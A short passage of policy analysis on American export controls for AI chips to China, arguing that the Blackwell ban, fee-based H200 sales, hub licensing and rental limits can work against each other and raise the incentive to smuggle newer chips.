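American policy now mixes these designs. It bars sales of Blackwell chips to China, allows sales of H200s for a fee, requires licenses for the main hubs and limits rentals. These rules can work against each other. H200 sales narrow the price gap for older chips, but the rental limit raises what Chinese companies will pay for newer ones, which smugglers now have the most reason to carry.
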